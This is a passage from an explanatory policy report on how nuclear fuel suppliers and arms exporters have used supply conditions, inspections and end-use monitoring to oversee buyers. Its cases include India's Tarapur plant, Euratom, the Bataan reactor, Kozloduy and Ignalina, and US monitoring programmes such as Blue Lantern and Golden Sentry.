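France later adopted the American condition and stopped supplying uranium in October 1993, which alarmed Indian officials, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993). India then bought fuel from China and later from Russia. In 2008, after India had held out for thirty years, the main nuclear exporters, at American urging, exempted it from the requirement to put all its plants under inspection.

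### South Africa makes its own

The United States had supplied South Africa with SAFARI-1, a research reactor fueled by highly enriched uranium, and had contracted to enrich fuel for Koeberg, a French-built power station near Cape Town. It stopped nuclear exports to South Africa after 1975. The executive branch later said that cooperation could continue only if South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and opened all its nuclear activities to inspection, according to GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981). By June 1980, Washington had left one export application undecided for five years instead of refusing it.

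South Africa had announced its own enrichment process in 1970 and was already building a pilot plant when the cut-off came. It ran the SAFARI-1 research reactor at reduced power until the plant could supply it, around 1981. The plant was too small to fuel the Koeberg power station, so South Africa bought enriched uranium in Europe through brokers and had it made into fuel in France. Koeberg's first reactor started in 1984. The cut-off therefore reduced SAFARI-1's output for about six years and seems to have delayed Koeberg little, if at all.

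The pilot plant also produced the uranium for six nuclear bombs. The fuel cut-off gave South Africa a respectable civilian reason to run the plant, but it did not cause the weapons programme, because work on the plant had begun well before. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, after dismantling the bombs. By then Cuban troops had left Angola and the government was negotiating the end of apartheid. Both changes explain the decision better than the fuel shortage, which South Africa had already overcome.

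### Euratom and the yearly waivers

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, made nuclear agreements for the countries of the European Community. Its agreements with the United States, from between 1958 and 1960, gave the US government no general right to approve the reprocessing of American fuel. The 1978 Act banned exports to any customer that had not granted this right, but offered Euratom a two-year exemption if it agreed within a month to renegotiate. Euratom refused, and American exports to it stopped.

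In July 1978, Euratom offered to "discuss" the agreements if the talks left out reprocessing until a large international study of the subject had finished. The United States accepted and resumed exports after a cut-off of about three months, which was too short to affect the electricity supply of countries with large stocks of fuel. GAO found that the cut-off seemed to have insulted the Europeans, and that some American officials thought it had not helped.

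From February 1980, the president extended the exemption one year at a time. Each extension implied that trade might stop the following year, but after several renewals European utilities had little reason to expect that. By early 1981 Euratom had still not agreed to anything it would call negotiations. GAO recommended abolishing the yearly decision because it caused irritation and served no useful purpose, but the extensions continued until a new agreement took effect in 1996. That agreement gave the United States the consent right it had sought for eighteen years, but the United States gave long-term consent in advance to reprocessing at European plants.

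Euratom's members had begun developing alternatives to American enrichment before the dispute, partly because of the risk of relying on one supplier. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had formed the enrichment company Urenco in 1971, France led a second consortium, Eurodif, and several European countries had bought enrichment from the Soviet Union. When the Act passed, Europe was only a few years from being able to do without American enrichment.

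### Reliability or the threat of a cut-off

GAO's advice changed as these suppliers appeared. In a 1976 report, GAO still thought that continued American dominance of nuclear sales, with the strongest practical precautions, offered the best chance of influencing other countries. By November 1980, it was calling the use of enrichment as leverage "an outdated and unrealistic idea". The United States held contracts for about 71 percent of foreign demand for enriched uranium in 1979, but the Department of Energy expected this share to fall to 43 percent by 1990. At customers' request, new American contracts let them cancel without charge if the United States added export conditions by law.

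At the Tarapur hearings, Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, argued that delivering the fuel would keep India bound by its existing promises for another year or two, giving Washington time for talks. If deliveries stopped, India might reprocess the spent fuel or end the inspections at Tarapur. The State Department warned that ending inspections would make India the first country to withdraw a plant from international safeguards. By stopping deliveries, the United States would also lose its standing to object.

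Rowen answered that the United States was giving in to blackmail. If it kept delivering fuel until the agreement expired in 1993, India would have about two tons of plutonium and no remaining obligations. Supplying the country that had most flagrantly abused a promise of peaceful use would also make it hard to refuse anyone else. Rowen had heard from Europeans and Japanese, whose trust Washington was trying to keep, that the shipments to India made American policy look unserious. He suggested supplying new fuel only if India returned the spent fuel. He was not sure that losing the contract to Moscow would be bad, since Moscow generally required its customers to return spent fuel.

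Rowen was right that the United States had gained nothing new by being a reliable supplier. Senator Abraham Ribicoff pointed out that it had already made two major concessions, by not protesting over the heavy water and by continuing shipments in 1979, without any progress in return. The talks that Christopher hoped for did not bring full inspection either. But Rowen's fear about 1993 did not come true, because India made a new safeguards agreement for Tarapur with the IAEA in 1994. Continued fuel supply, first American and then French, probably helped to preserve India's promise to accept safeguards at Tarapur, which was a small concession, but it was not enough to make India agree to open its weapons programme.

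Canada had more success with a cut-off. After India's test, it demanded stricter terms for its natural uranium, and in 1977 it stopped deliveries to Japan and the European Community. Both accepted new terms in 1978, although the European deal postponed the hardest questions about reprocessing. Neff and Jacoby note that Canada and Australia were so important to the uranium market that the withdrawal of either could threaten supplies for years. Australia had largely kept out of the market from 1972 to 1976, so Canada's customers had few other suppliers. They also did not want bombs, so they could accept tighter control of their uranium without giving up a weapons programme.

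The 1981 audit shows that the United States got terms more easily from partners that caused little worry about weapons. American negotiators chose to begin with the partners most likely to agree. After three years, they had revised the agreements with Australia, Canada, Indonesia and the IAEA, none of which caused much worry. The agreements with seventeen other countries and Euratom had not changed, including those with Argentina, Brazil, India and South Africa. Australia and Canada also insisted on reciprocal consent rights, so the United States might need their permission to reprocess uranium it had bought from them.

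GAO still recommended keeping most of the Act, continuing to tie supply to a customer's conduct, and making decisions more predictable. It also found that foreign interest in enrichment and reprocessing had declined somewhat since 1978, but could not say how much of the decline was due to American policy. Miller's argument that sanctions worked mainly by discouraging new programmes might explain part of it, but the slump in reactor orders had also weakened the case for building fuel plants.

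Predictable decisions would have helped with customers such as Japan, which wanted to know when it could reprocess, but would have done little about India, which understood the American condition well. The Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb* argued later in the 1980s that the United States hardly used the controls it already had, and that they might still confine India's programme to peaceful uses if India's other suppliers joined in. This approach was more promising than a cut-off by one country, but it required France to give up a sale that Washington had just asked it to make.

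### Russian fuel for Soviet-designed reactors

Buyers could switch enrichment suppliers because enriched uranium from one plant is much like that from another. Fuel assemblies, the finished bundles of fuel rods, are much harder to replace. The VVER, the Soviet-designed reactor common in Eastern Europe, takes hexagonal assemblies, while most Western reactors take square ones. A substitute has to fit, let water through at the right rate and stay straight under radiation, because control rods can stick in a bent assembly.

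Regulators usually want to see a few new fuel assemblies run beside the old ones for several years before they allow a full load. Szegedi (2026), in *From Nuclear Spring to Fuel-Cycle Bottlenecks*, therefore treats reactor-by-reactor licensing as a separate limit on supply, alongside uranium and factory capacity. A utility could have plenty of enriched uranium but no fuel it was allowed to load.

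The Czech Republic chose Westinghouse to fuel its Temelín plant in 1993, and the first reactor started on Westinghouse fuel about seven years later, in 2000. Some of the assemblies bent in use, and the plant switched to Russian fuel in 2010. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Czech utility signed with Westinghouse again, for deliveries from 2024.

Ukraine's change from Russian to Westinghouse fuel took longer, at eighteen years, and for the last nine of them Ukraine was in armed conflict with Russia. *Reframing the U.S. Role in a New Nuclear Renaissance* (Helmeci and Goldman, 2025) reports that Ukraine put trial Westinghouse assemblies into a reactor at its South Ukraine plant in 2005 and received a larger order in 2009. In 2012 operators found damaged assemblies, and Westinghouse had to strengthen the design. Helmeci and Goldman date the end of Ukraine's Russian fuel purchases to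 2020, but its two smaller VVERs, at Rivne, needed a different assembly and received their first Westinghouse fuel only in 2023.

Ordinary competition had lengthened the wait. A group including Westinghouse supplied fuel for the small type of VVER in Finland from 2001 to 2007, then lost the business to Russia and shelved its fuel design. In 2015 Euratom spent €2 million on a project to revive it. Two larger projects followed in 2023 and 2024, bringing the total to more than €30 million. That is still small compared with the roughly $433 million a year that Helmeci and Goldman estimate Russia would lose if the operators of all the VVERs they counted outside Ukraine stopped buying its fuel. But utilities had little reason to pay for a second supplier while the first was cheap and delivered on time.

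About 20 of the European Union's roughly 100 reactors are VVERs, so at most a fifth of them depended on Russian assemblies in 2026. The true share is lower, because Bulgaria, Finland and the Czech Republic have begun to load or take delivery of Westinghouse fuel. Hungary and Slovakia are further behind, and both have contracts with the French company Framatome. The exact share depends on how one counts Framatome's fuel. The company could not yet make VVER assemblies on its own in late 2025, and Helmeci and Goldman warn that it may have to use Russian designs under licence. Reactors loaded with such fuel would still need Russian cooperation.

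Russia has mostly used these ties to win business and political goodwill. Its state company, Rosatom, sells reactors with fuel, training and often a government loan. In Bangladesh, Russia is reportedly financing 90 percent of a project expected to cost at least $12.6 billion. Russia kept delivering nuclear fuel to EU customers after 2022, even as it cut their gas. It may have gained more from this than from threatening to withhold the fuel, since Hungary's government under Viktor Orbán opposed European sanctions on the Russian nuclear industry for years.

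The return of spent fuel is the main safety condition in this trade. The Soviet Union imposed it on most customers to keep them from obtaining plutonium. Russia now sells the same service as a convenience to buyers with nowhere to put the waste. In 2005, however, Russia required Iran to agree to return spent fuel from its Bushehr reactor before Russia would send any fuel. In March 2007 the *New York Times* reported that Russia had also told Iran it would withhold the fuel unless Iran suspended enrichment. Russia denied this and blamed late payments. Iran continued enriching, and Russia delivered the first fuel that December.

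## What nuclear suppliers did not oversee: reactor safety and exported material

In the disputes over enrichment, reprocessing and spent fuel, suppliers were trying to keep buyers from making bombs. They rarely used the same leverage to prevent accidents, although a meltdown abroad would damage the reactor maker's reputation and frighten its other customers. The United States had a clear opportunity to make reactor safety a condition of supply in the late 1970s, when Westinghouse applied to export a reactor to the Philippines.

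### The reactor at Bataan

In June 1974 the Philippine state power company agreed to buy the country's first power reactor, a 620-megawatt plant, from Westinghouse. The site was Napot Point in Bataan province, on the flank of the volcano Mount Natib. Judges Wilkey and Robinson (1981) recount the sale in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the lawsuit over the reactor's export licence. The Export-Import Bank, which lends US government money to foreign buyers of American goods, authorized more than $600 million in loans and guarantees in January 1976. Westinghouse did not apply for the export licence until that November, and construction went ahead with parts that didn't need one.

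In January 1978 the State Department asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to hold the application while it looked further into the site and alleged irregularities in the contract. The site, Napot Point, is in an earthquake zone, about twelve miles from what was then the American naval base at Subic Bay. The delay may have helped, because the Philippine regulator called in the IAEA, whose experts reported that July. They described the risk from nearby volcanoes as "unique to the industry" and advised that the design allow for an eruption of Mount Natib. The US Geological Survey refused to certify a study of the site by an American engineering firm that the Philippines had hired.

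After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, President Ferdinand Marcos suspended construction and appointed a commission to review the plant. In September, the US executive branch told the NRC that the reactor met every licensing requirement. In November, the commission concluded that the plant "as designed is not safe". Marcos then pressed the supplier for a safer plant, saying he would cancel the reactor unless Westinghouse fixed it.

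The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1980) limited its review of reactor exports to effects on American territory and the "global commons", areas such as the high seas and Antarctica that belong to no country. The NRC judged that even a meltdown at Bataan would have an insignificant effect on either, and it issued the licence on 6 May 1980. The order also ruled out considering health and safety effects in decisions on fuel and components, so the NRC would not use recurring fuel licences to press buyers about accidents, as the United States could about weapons.

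Three of the five commissioners supported this limit, arguing that American laws do not normally apply in other countries and that the NRC could not insist on visiting a foreign site. One of the three, Victor Gilinsky, added that safety depends heavily on the training of operators and managers, which the NRC could not judge.

Peter Bradford, who voted against the licence, thought instead that the United States should at least give advice beforehand on the site, the design and the Philippine regulator, because it would have little control over how the plant ran. He would have refused an export on these grounds only in an extraordinary case. The chairman, John Ahearne, agreed that the NRC had no authority over effects on Filipinos but wanted a limited review of the risk to American interests there.

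### Should one country license another's reactors?

Environmental groups, including one from the Philippines, took the NRC to court. In March 1981 the two judges upheld the licence for different reasons.

Malcolm Wilkey reasoned that making a licence depend on American safety standards would direct the buyer's choices almost as effectively as a law. The Philippine government made the same objection in a brief to the court, and warned that such a policy could make it harder for the United States to keep bases abroad. Wilkey also thought that Congress had wanted the United States to be a predictable supplier. He argued that long safety reviews would send customers to other sellers, and that those customers would then not get the safety features of American reactors.

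There is also a practical case for leaving safety to the buyer's government. A safety regulator has to inspect a plant for decades and be able to shut it down. The NRC could do neither in Bataan, and its approval might have given the Philippine regulator an excuse to check less.

Spottswood Robinson voted with Wilkey only because courts defer to an agency when the law is unclear. He pointed out that the licensing takes place inside the United States, so a safety review would not apply American law abroad. He also doubted that the Philippine government spoke for all Filipinos, since it had approved the plant under martial law and, according to the groups that sued, suppressed opposition to it. He argued that good operators could not make up for a badly designed plant, and he was troubled that the State Department had done the only extensive technical evaluation while the NRC's experts stood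 aside.

Wilkey's argument is a good reason not to let the NRC veto foreign reactors, but a weak reason to reject Bradford's proposal, which would mostly have given the buyer information. The NRC agreed in April 1980 to send the Philippines its guidelines and safety reports, but these were no substitute for an assessment of Bataan. The appeal to sovereignty is also hard to reconcile with the 1978 Act, under which the United States required buyers to accept inspections because it feared they might build a bomb.

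The ruling did not forbid safety reviews. Wilkey accepted that the NRC could refuse a licence over foreign health and safety effects in "unusual circumstances", although he did not think volcanoes, earthquakes and American bases qualified. *Nuclear power plant licensing*, a law journal article on the case, also concludes that the ruling set no precedent against future reviews.

Westinghouse finished the plant in the mid-1980s, but it never received fuel. BusinessWorld's *PHL targets 2026 to start accepting nuclear energy project proposals* says it was mothballed because of the Chernobyl accident and the revolution that overthrew Marcos, both in 1986. The Philippines went on paying for the plant until 2007, according to Asian Journal's *Bataan nuclear plant’s future hinges on new independent regulator*. Cepeda (2026) reports in *Ghosts of Bataan* that the government is now trying to revive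 it. A South Korean company agreed in 2024 to study whether the plant could start up, and an IAEA mission has recommended new earthquake studies first.

### Kozloduy and Ignalina

Outsiders who considered some Eastern European reactors unsafe did get governments to shut them down. Bulgaria had four early Soviet pressurized-water reactors at Kozloduy, and Lithuania had two reactors at Ignalina of the same general type as Chernobyl's. None of the six had the full containment building that Western regulators expected. Western governments had no fuel to withhold, because the fuel came from Russia, which was not asking for the reactors to be closed.

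They first tried offering money. In 1993 the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which lends to former communist countries, began managing a fund for urgent safety work. Bulgaria accepted a grant of about €24 million for Kozloduy and agreed to close the four units later in the decade if it had other power by then. It made the improvements but kept the reactors running. Lithuania accepted a similar grant in 1994 and promised not to replace Ignalina's fuel channels, the tubes that hold the fuel. Keeping that promise would eventually have forced the reactors to close.

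Both countries also wanted to join the European Union. In October 1999 the European Commission recommended opening membership talks with Bulgaria only if, by the end of the year, it set acceptable closing dates for the four units. Bulgaria agreed in November, and in December EU leaders invited it to begin talks. Bulgaria shut two units at the end of 2002 and the other two on 31 December 2006, the day before it joined. Lithuania accepted closing dates in its accession treaty and shut its reactors at the end of 2004 and 2009.

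This is strong evidence of leverage, because both countries would have preferred to keep the plants running. Ignalina's second reactor supplied about 70 percent of Lithuania's electricity in its last year. In a referendum in October 2008, almost nine in ten voters wanted to extend its life, but turnout was too low for the result to count. When Russia's dispute with Ukraine cut off Bulgaria's gas in January 2009, the president called for restarting a unit at Kozloduy, but the unit stayed shut.

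By then both countries had joined, so the EU could no longer withhold membership. It could still take them to court for breaking the accession treaties, and it was paying for much of the dismantling, partly through funds that the EBRD managed. The European Court of Auditors put EU support for closing these reactors and two in Slovakia from 1999 to 2020 at €3.8 billion. No other organization could offer Bulgaria and Lithuania the same markets, money and political standing.

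The EU's demand for closure was also easy to check. Anyone can tell whether a large reactor is supplying electricity, while judging whether its staff run it safely takes long and expert observation. But the demand did not allow for safety improvements. An IAEA mission in 2002 found that Kozloduy's third and fourth units had improved to the level of similar plants elsewhere, and Bulgaria argued that they could safely continue, but the EU held it to the agreed closure date.

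### Locating exported uranium

The United States kept consent rights over the nuclear material it had exported. It could use its right over transfers to other countries only if it had some way of knowing when material had moved. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office that had earlier reviewed the 1978 Act, examined what American agencies knew about this material.

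The most sensitive exports were highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 percent uranium-235 and fueled many research reactors. In 1992 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to report where all the exported material was. U.S. agencies estimated that 17,500 kilograms were abroad but could verify the location of only 1,160 kilograms, less than 7 percent. American figures matched the foreign holder's in 22 cases and differed in 6. In another 8 cases the holder did not answer in time. The agencies did not repeat the exercise in the next eighteen years.

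The remaining 16,340 kilograms were not necessarily missing. The NRC had only ninety days to do the work, and officials later told GAO that more than 10,000 kilograms were in fuel from special reactors in Germany, France and Japan, where they considered it well protected. But the United States could not have known whether a partner was moving material without permission.

The 123 agreements did not require partners to report regularly on how much material they held and at which sites. Nearly all the agreements let the United States ask for an inventory, but it seldom asked. It compared records every year with only five partners, and it reviewed holdings site by site with only one of them. The annual report for Japan was 69 pages long, while the one for Euratom, which covered 27 countries, was one page.

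IAEA inspections did not fill this gap. Inspectors do not record which supplier has rights over the material they check, and the IAEA keeps each country's figures confidential. So a country could be under full international inspection while its supplier did not know where the supplied uranium was.

Australia, which then exported about 13 percent of the world's uranium, reconciled its records with every partner each year and reported the results to its parliament. American officials objected that the agreements were reciprocal, so if Australia listed its few sites holding American material, the United States would have to list the hundreds of American sites holding Australian material. The United States could therefore have known more about where its exported material was, but it was unwilling to provide the same information in return.

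### Checking the guards and fences

From 1974, American teams visited foreign sites to check whether guards, fences and alarms met the IAEA's security guidelines. Partner countries had to guarantee adequate security, but their agreements with the United States gave it no right to check, so each visit needed permission. In 55 visits between 1994 and 2010, the teams found that sites met the guidelines on 27 and fell short on 21. The results of the other 7 are unknown. These figures do not measure how secure the average site was, because the teams gave priority to countries with the most dangerous material and to places with known problems.

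In 13 of the 21 cases where a site fell short, the teams took at least five years to return. They aimed to visit every country with large amounts of weapon-usable material once every five years, but GAO estimated that they had missed this target in 21 countries and met it in two. The teams had never visited 12 sites that had received large amounts of this material.

Energy Department officials argued that the best measure of success was that no American material had been stolen from a foreign site since the 1970s, when someone took two fuel rods of low-enriched uranium. This is some reassurance, but an exporter without an inventory of its exported material depends on the site's operator to notice and report a theft.

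The teams had more influence when a buyer wanted something. In two cases since 2000, a country applied for additional highly enriched uranium and an American team then visited the site that would receive it. But fewer countries needed this fuel, partly because the United States was helping reactors switch to safer fuel, so such opportunities were becoming rarer. Elsewhere the teams relied on persuasion and money. One country built fences and installed sensors after a visit, while another turned down American help with security for nine years. The United States had never used its right to demand the return of exported material.

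The Energy Department, the State Department and the NRC rejected most of the audit's conclusions. They called a full inventory impractical and unwarranted, and said that IAEA safeguards already helped account for the material. They argued that a right of access might strain relations with partners and lead them to demand entry to American nuclear sites. The State Department added that its teams had been able to visit every site they had asked to see. GAO accepted that reciprocity was a real concern, but noted that the United States had recently negotiated better access in an arrangement with India.

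Some oversight did improve. GAO later reported, in following up on its recommendations, that the Energy Department had completed a first inventory of American highly enriched uranium abroad in 2013 and that the agencies had adopted a formal method for choosing which sites to visit. By 2017 the department had also begun to reconcile its plutonium records, a task it expected to take years.

*Fed Agencies Fail To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material* (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015) describes another GAO report, which found that American teams had not visited eleven sites for more than twenty years. Those sites held over 3,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium, and the Energy Department named access as one obstacle to visits. That August, the State Department told GAO it had not sought a right of access in new agreements because it did not believe partners would accept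 one.

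## How arms exporters check on weapons they have sold

A government that buys American weapons promises in the sales agreement to let US officials observe how it keeps and uses them. Officials therefore do not have to ask permission for each visit, as the American teams that checked the guards and fences around exported nuclear material did. US officials have a lot to observe, since the United States transferred a record $117.9 billion worth of arms, military services and related support to other countries in fiscal 2024, according to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), an audit of how the State Department handles suspected breaches.

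### Purpose, transfer and security

The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which manages government arms sales for the Pentagon, lists three duties that a buyer accepts in the *End Use Monitoring* chapter of its rulebook. The buyer must use the weapons only for their intended purpose, guard them about as well as the United States would, and get written American consent before passing them to anyone outside its own government. The United States has a similar consent right over spent reactor fuel.

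The duty to use the weapons only for permitted purposes is the loosest of the three. If an agreement doesn't define those purposes, American law limits the buyer to a short list that includes internal security and legitimate self-defence. Most governments would describe any war they fight in those terms. The other two duties are easier to check, because an exporter can count the missiles and inspect the storeroom locks.

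Under US law, a buyer that commits a "substantial" violation becomes ineligible for further arms until the president determines that the violation has stopped and accepts assurances that it will not recur. The president can let some sales continue by certifying that stopping them would seriously harm American security.

The United States has two programmes that check whether buyers keep their promises. The State Department's Blue Lantern covers weapons that companies sell abroad under an export licence. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry covers weapons that the US government sells or gives to other governments.

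### Blue Lantern and commercial sales

The US State Department set up the Blue Lantern programme in 1990. According to the Federation of American Scientists, officials use it to examine suspicious licence requests before approving them, and to follow up reports that a buyer diverted or misused goods after they arrived. They find many cases by comparing the names on licence applications with a watch list, which held about 295,000 names in 2025. They then try to find out whether the foreign company exists, ordered the goods and can store them safely.

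The department began more than 390 checks in 82 countries in fiscal 2025, up from 292 the year before, according to a summary of its annual report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It closed more than 350 cases and judged 27 percent of them unfavorable. The most common reason, in 55 cases, was a refusal to cooperate. In 29 cases, officials found damaging information about the foreign party or considered that party unreliable. They could not confirm an order or delivery in 20 cases, and in 9 they could not confirm that the foreign party existed.

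The department treats a refusal to cooperate as a failed check, so a company can't protect its supply by keeping inspectors out. After an unfavorable result, the department may deny the licence, remove the company from it, or add the company to the watch list. A single foreign distributor is seldom important to American security, so the United States loses little by imposing these penalties, and buyers have good reason to believe that it will.

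The 27 percent is not an estimate of how many American weapons are diverted, because officials choose cases that look odd. The National Law Review reported that the checks covered only about 1 percent of licences in fiscal 2020. Some checks take place before shipment, when an unfavorable result can prevent a diversion. The regional figures are too small to show trends. Half the cases closed in South and Central Asia were unfavorable in 2025, up from one in six the year before, but the region accounted for only about sixteen of the new checks.

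### Counting missiles under Golden Sentry

Officers in the military section of each US embassy carry out most Golden Sentry inspections. The same officers help manage arms sales and work with the host country's armed forces.

Officers who monitor American weapons abroad must make at least one routine check every quarter, usually while visiting a base for some other reason. GAO auditors went along on one visit. The officers looked at American helicopters under maintenance, saw nothing wrong, and afterwards recorded on a form whether they had reported a potential violation. In another case, an officer noticed markings on American vehicles suggesting that the buyer's army had given them to a unit the United States had not approved. A single check can meet the quarterly minimum even in a country with thousands of American trucks and rifles, so routine monitoring detects only what officers happen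 to see.

The Pentagon reserves enhanced monitoring for items whose loss would do the most damage, including those that contain sensitive technology or encryption and those that are easy to carry off and hide, such as shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. Before most of these items are delivered, American inspectors certify the building where the buyer will keep them. The military service supplying the items also sends their serial numbers to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) for its database.

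Once a year, an embassy officer takes the list of serial numbers to the storage site, finds each item and works through a checklist on its physical security. During one of these checks, an officer discovered that some night-vision devices had gone missing. Another officer told GAO that he always checked the seals on missile containers and, if one was broken, would examine the missile for signs of tampering. Intact seals are useful evidence because a buyer could keep every missile it bought and still break the agreement by taking one apart to copy it.

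The buyer must also report each specially monitored missile it fires in tests, training or combat. Inventories are a weaker check on these reports, because an officer at a depot cannot confirm what happened to a missile the buyer says it fired.

DSCA sends its own teams to assess both the embassy officers and the buyer. Ninety days before a visit, it tells the embassy which items it has chosen to inspect. The embassy may suggest adding or removing some, and by fifteen days before the visit it has confirmed with the buyer what the team will see at each site. In that time, a government could easily replace a broken lock or recover goggles it had lent to a militia, though one that had sold a missile would still struggle to produce one with the right serial number. DSCA can also order a special check when it suspects a breach, and under its rules this should happen as soon as travel can be arranged.

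### What became of 158 incidents

By February 2025, DSCA was tracking 158 incidents in which a buyer might have broken its terms. Most had reached the State Department between 2019 and 2024. The department must decide whether a violation occurred and how to respond. GAO examined how well it did this for transfers between governments. The auditors analysed the tracker, reviewed the department's documents, interviewed officers at ten diplomatic posts, visited five countries and studied 12 incidents of varied types more closely. They did not choose the 12 at random, so the cases illustrate what can go wrong but not how often it does.

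Embassy officers detected many of the incidents themselves, and buyers reported 15, including losses and storage problems. American officials learned of 12 from news or social media, including CNN and X, but of only 4 from compliance visits by the Defense Security Cooperation Agency. The Government Accountability Office also found three incidents that had been reported to the State Department but not entered in the tracker.

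State Department officials can add their findings to the tracker, but they often left it blank.

| What the tracker showed about the State Department's work | Open cases | Closed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Clear finding | 0 | 32 |
| Some information, but no clear finding | 20 | 30 |
| No status or finding | 33 | 43 |

The bottom row contains 76 incidents, almost half the total. Officials sometimes reached a conclusion without recording it, so a blank entry doesn't prove that nobody investigated. But when GAO asked for documents on 12 incidents it had chosen, the department could document findings or actions for only two. Its officials searched their old emails for the rest.

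Some of the neglected cases were serious. A 2022 entry in the tracker described an adversary obtaining American items, including an anti-tank missile identified by serial number. The case was marked closed in 2024, but the responsible official told GAO that he had never investigated it. Another official could not remember a 2020 report that an American military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organization.

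Since January 2019 the department has reported three violations to Congress. It gave an informal briefing about items that a buyer had failed to secure, and sent written reports on two incidents in one country where a hostile non-state group was operating American vehicles. The department took thirty weeks to decide on and report the second incident. It judged none of the three violations substantial, so none met the legal standard for barring further sales. The law requires a report to Congress when a substantial violation *may* have occurred, but officials told GAO that they typically wait until they have confirmed one.

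While the 12 incidents were under investigation, the United States approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 buyers. This figure can easily be given too much weight. In one case, the department found no violation because the agreement had not clearly limited how the buyer could use the aircraft. Stopping every sale to an ally during every inquiry would also be a very heavy penalty for what might turn out to be a minor lapse, such as a missing padlock.

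Officials assessing a new sale may not know what an earlier inquiry found, or even that there was one. In early 2025 the department had not finished investigating whether a buyer had tampered with an American weapon in November 2023, but the United States was already considering sending that buyer similar weapons.

The department does sometimes act. After it confirmed one unauthorized transfer, it paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars.

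### Reasons not to report

GAO blamed the poor records mainly on missing guidance. The State Department had not told embassy officers which incidents to report or how soon, and its officials disagreed about whether a hole in a fence had to be reported. They said other work had left them too little time to write the guidance.

The officers also have a reason not to report problems. A Pentagon official told GAO that officers might not report badly secured night-vision devices because a report could disrupt relations with the buyer. Officers in four countries said they might first work with the buyer to fix a problem such as the wrong type of lock. This is often sensible, since an informal request may get the lock changed within a week, while a formal inquiry could take years. But a buyer can then make the same mistake repeatedly and still have a clean record in Washington when it asks for more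 weapons.

GAO found a similar conflict of interest in firearms exports. Commerce Department staff may promote American guns to a foreign distributor and later have to check that distributor. An unfavorable result could restrict the exports they were promoting.

Before the United States can punish a breach, an officer has to notice and report it, and the State Department has to investigate it and decide to act. If each of these four steps happened half the time, to use an invented figure, only one breach in sixteen would lead to a penalty. More inspections would improve only the first step.

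GAO made six recommendations, including written rules for reporting and investigating incidents. The department agreed to all six, but GAO still lists them as open.

### Monitoring during a war

Inspectors have the most trouble reaching weapons during a war, when the weapons are also most likely to be lost or captured. In October 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Pentagon had too few people in Ukraine to follow its own monitoring rules there, Federal Times (2024) reported. In February 2023, 87 percent of the specially monitored items in Ukraine were overdue in the tracking databases, according to Breaking Defense (2024). The share was still 60 percent that June. The inspector general blamed a shortage of monitoring staff and limits on their travel.

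By May 2024 only 12 percent of the monitored weapons in Ukraine were overdue for inventory, although the total value of monitored weapons had grown from $1.69 billion to $2.61 billion. DoD OIG (2024), the inspector general's follow-up report, credited Ukrainian self-reporting and better inventory procedures at the US embassy's military office.

The US Defense Security Cooperation Agency changed its rules in 2022 to let buyers in war zones count their own weapons. Under the current rules, American officials or their contractors record the serial number of every specially monitored item before it enters the war zone. The buyer then submits its own inventories and loss reports, sometimes using approved barcode scanners, and the database marks these items "Observed by Partner Nation". Comparing the two sets of records can reveal errors, and in Ukraine it revealed discrepancies.

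Self-reporting also changed what the overdue rate measured, so the fall to 12 percent does not mean that Americans had seen the other 88 percent of the items. A corrupt commander could have sold a missile and reported it as fired. But Ukraine's government had strong reasons to prevent this, because its army needed the missiles and its defence depended on further deliveries. Self-reports from a government that wanted to pass the weapons on would deserve much less trust.

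U.S. monitoring of weapons supplied to Israel got worse during the war with Hamas. The Defense Department inspector general's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) found that 69 percent of the specially monitored items available for inspection had up-to-date checks before the war began in October 2023, according to the Dayton Daily News. By November 2024, the figure was 44 percent, and the rest were more than thirty days overdue. Nearly a third of the items already lacked a current check before the war, though the Jerusalem Post described American officials as largely compliant in that period.

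The embassy's military office also failed to keep accurate records of items that Israel had deployed or used up. Noury (2025) reports in *Defense News* that officials could not track 42 deliveries of more than four million munitions between October 2023 and April 2024, because Israel had already deployed much of the equipment.

An overdue inventory means only that nobody has checked the weapons recently, so these figures don't show whether everything is in place or whether Israel misused weapons or gave them to anyone else. The audit warned that adversaries in the region could acquire sensitive weapons if the United States did not account for them properly.

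The US embassy office in Israel reportedly fell behind on weapons inspections because of the fighting, a staff shortage and State Department travel restrictions. Threatening to withhold weapons from Israel would not have solved any of these problems. More staff or remote inspections might have helped, but the Defense Security Cooperation Agency and the regional military command did not notice how far the office had fallen behind because neither had inspected it. Both agreed to review its work in 2026.

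### Germany's inspections after delivery

For a long time, Germany checked buyers before approving a sale, then trusted their written promises about where the weapons would go. The gunmaker Heckler & Koch's exports to Mexico showed the weakness of this approach. Between 2006 and 2009, the company shipped thousands of rifles that ended up with police in Guerrero and other Mexican states where Germany had not approved deliveries. In 2019, a court in Stuttgart convicted two former employees over the exports.

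In 2015 the German government decided to make inspections after delivery a condition of some arms sales. The policy applies mainly to small arms sold to countries other than EU members, NATO members and a few close partners. The buyer agrees in its end-use certificate to let German officials visit and check whether the approved user still has the weapons. The first inspection took place in India in 2017. A buyer that refuses a visit or passes the weapons on can expect Germany to stop approving arms exports to it until it fixes the problem.

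Germany's system is much smaller than Golden Sentry. It has made only a few visits a year and does not try to count every sensitive item annually. But the officials who travel from Germany do not have to work with the buyer's army every day, so they may find it easier than an American embassy officer would to report a problem. The visits are also well suited to detecting breaches like the one in Mexico. An inspector with a list of serial numbers would have found rifles missing from the police forces that were supposed to have them, whatever the paperwork showed.

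### How buyers use the weapons

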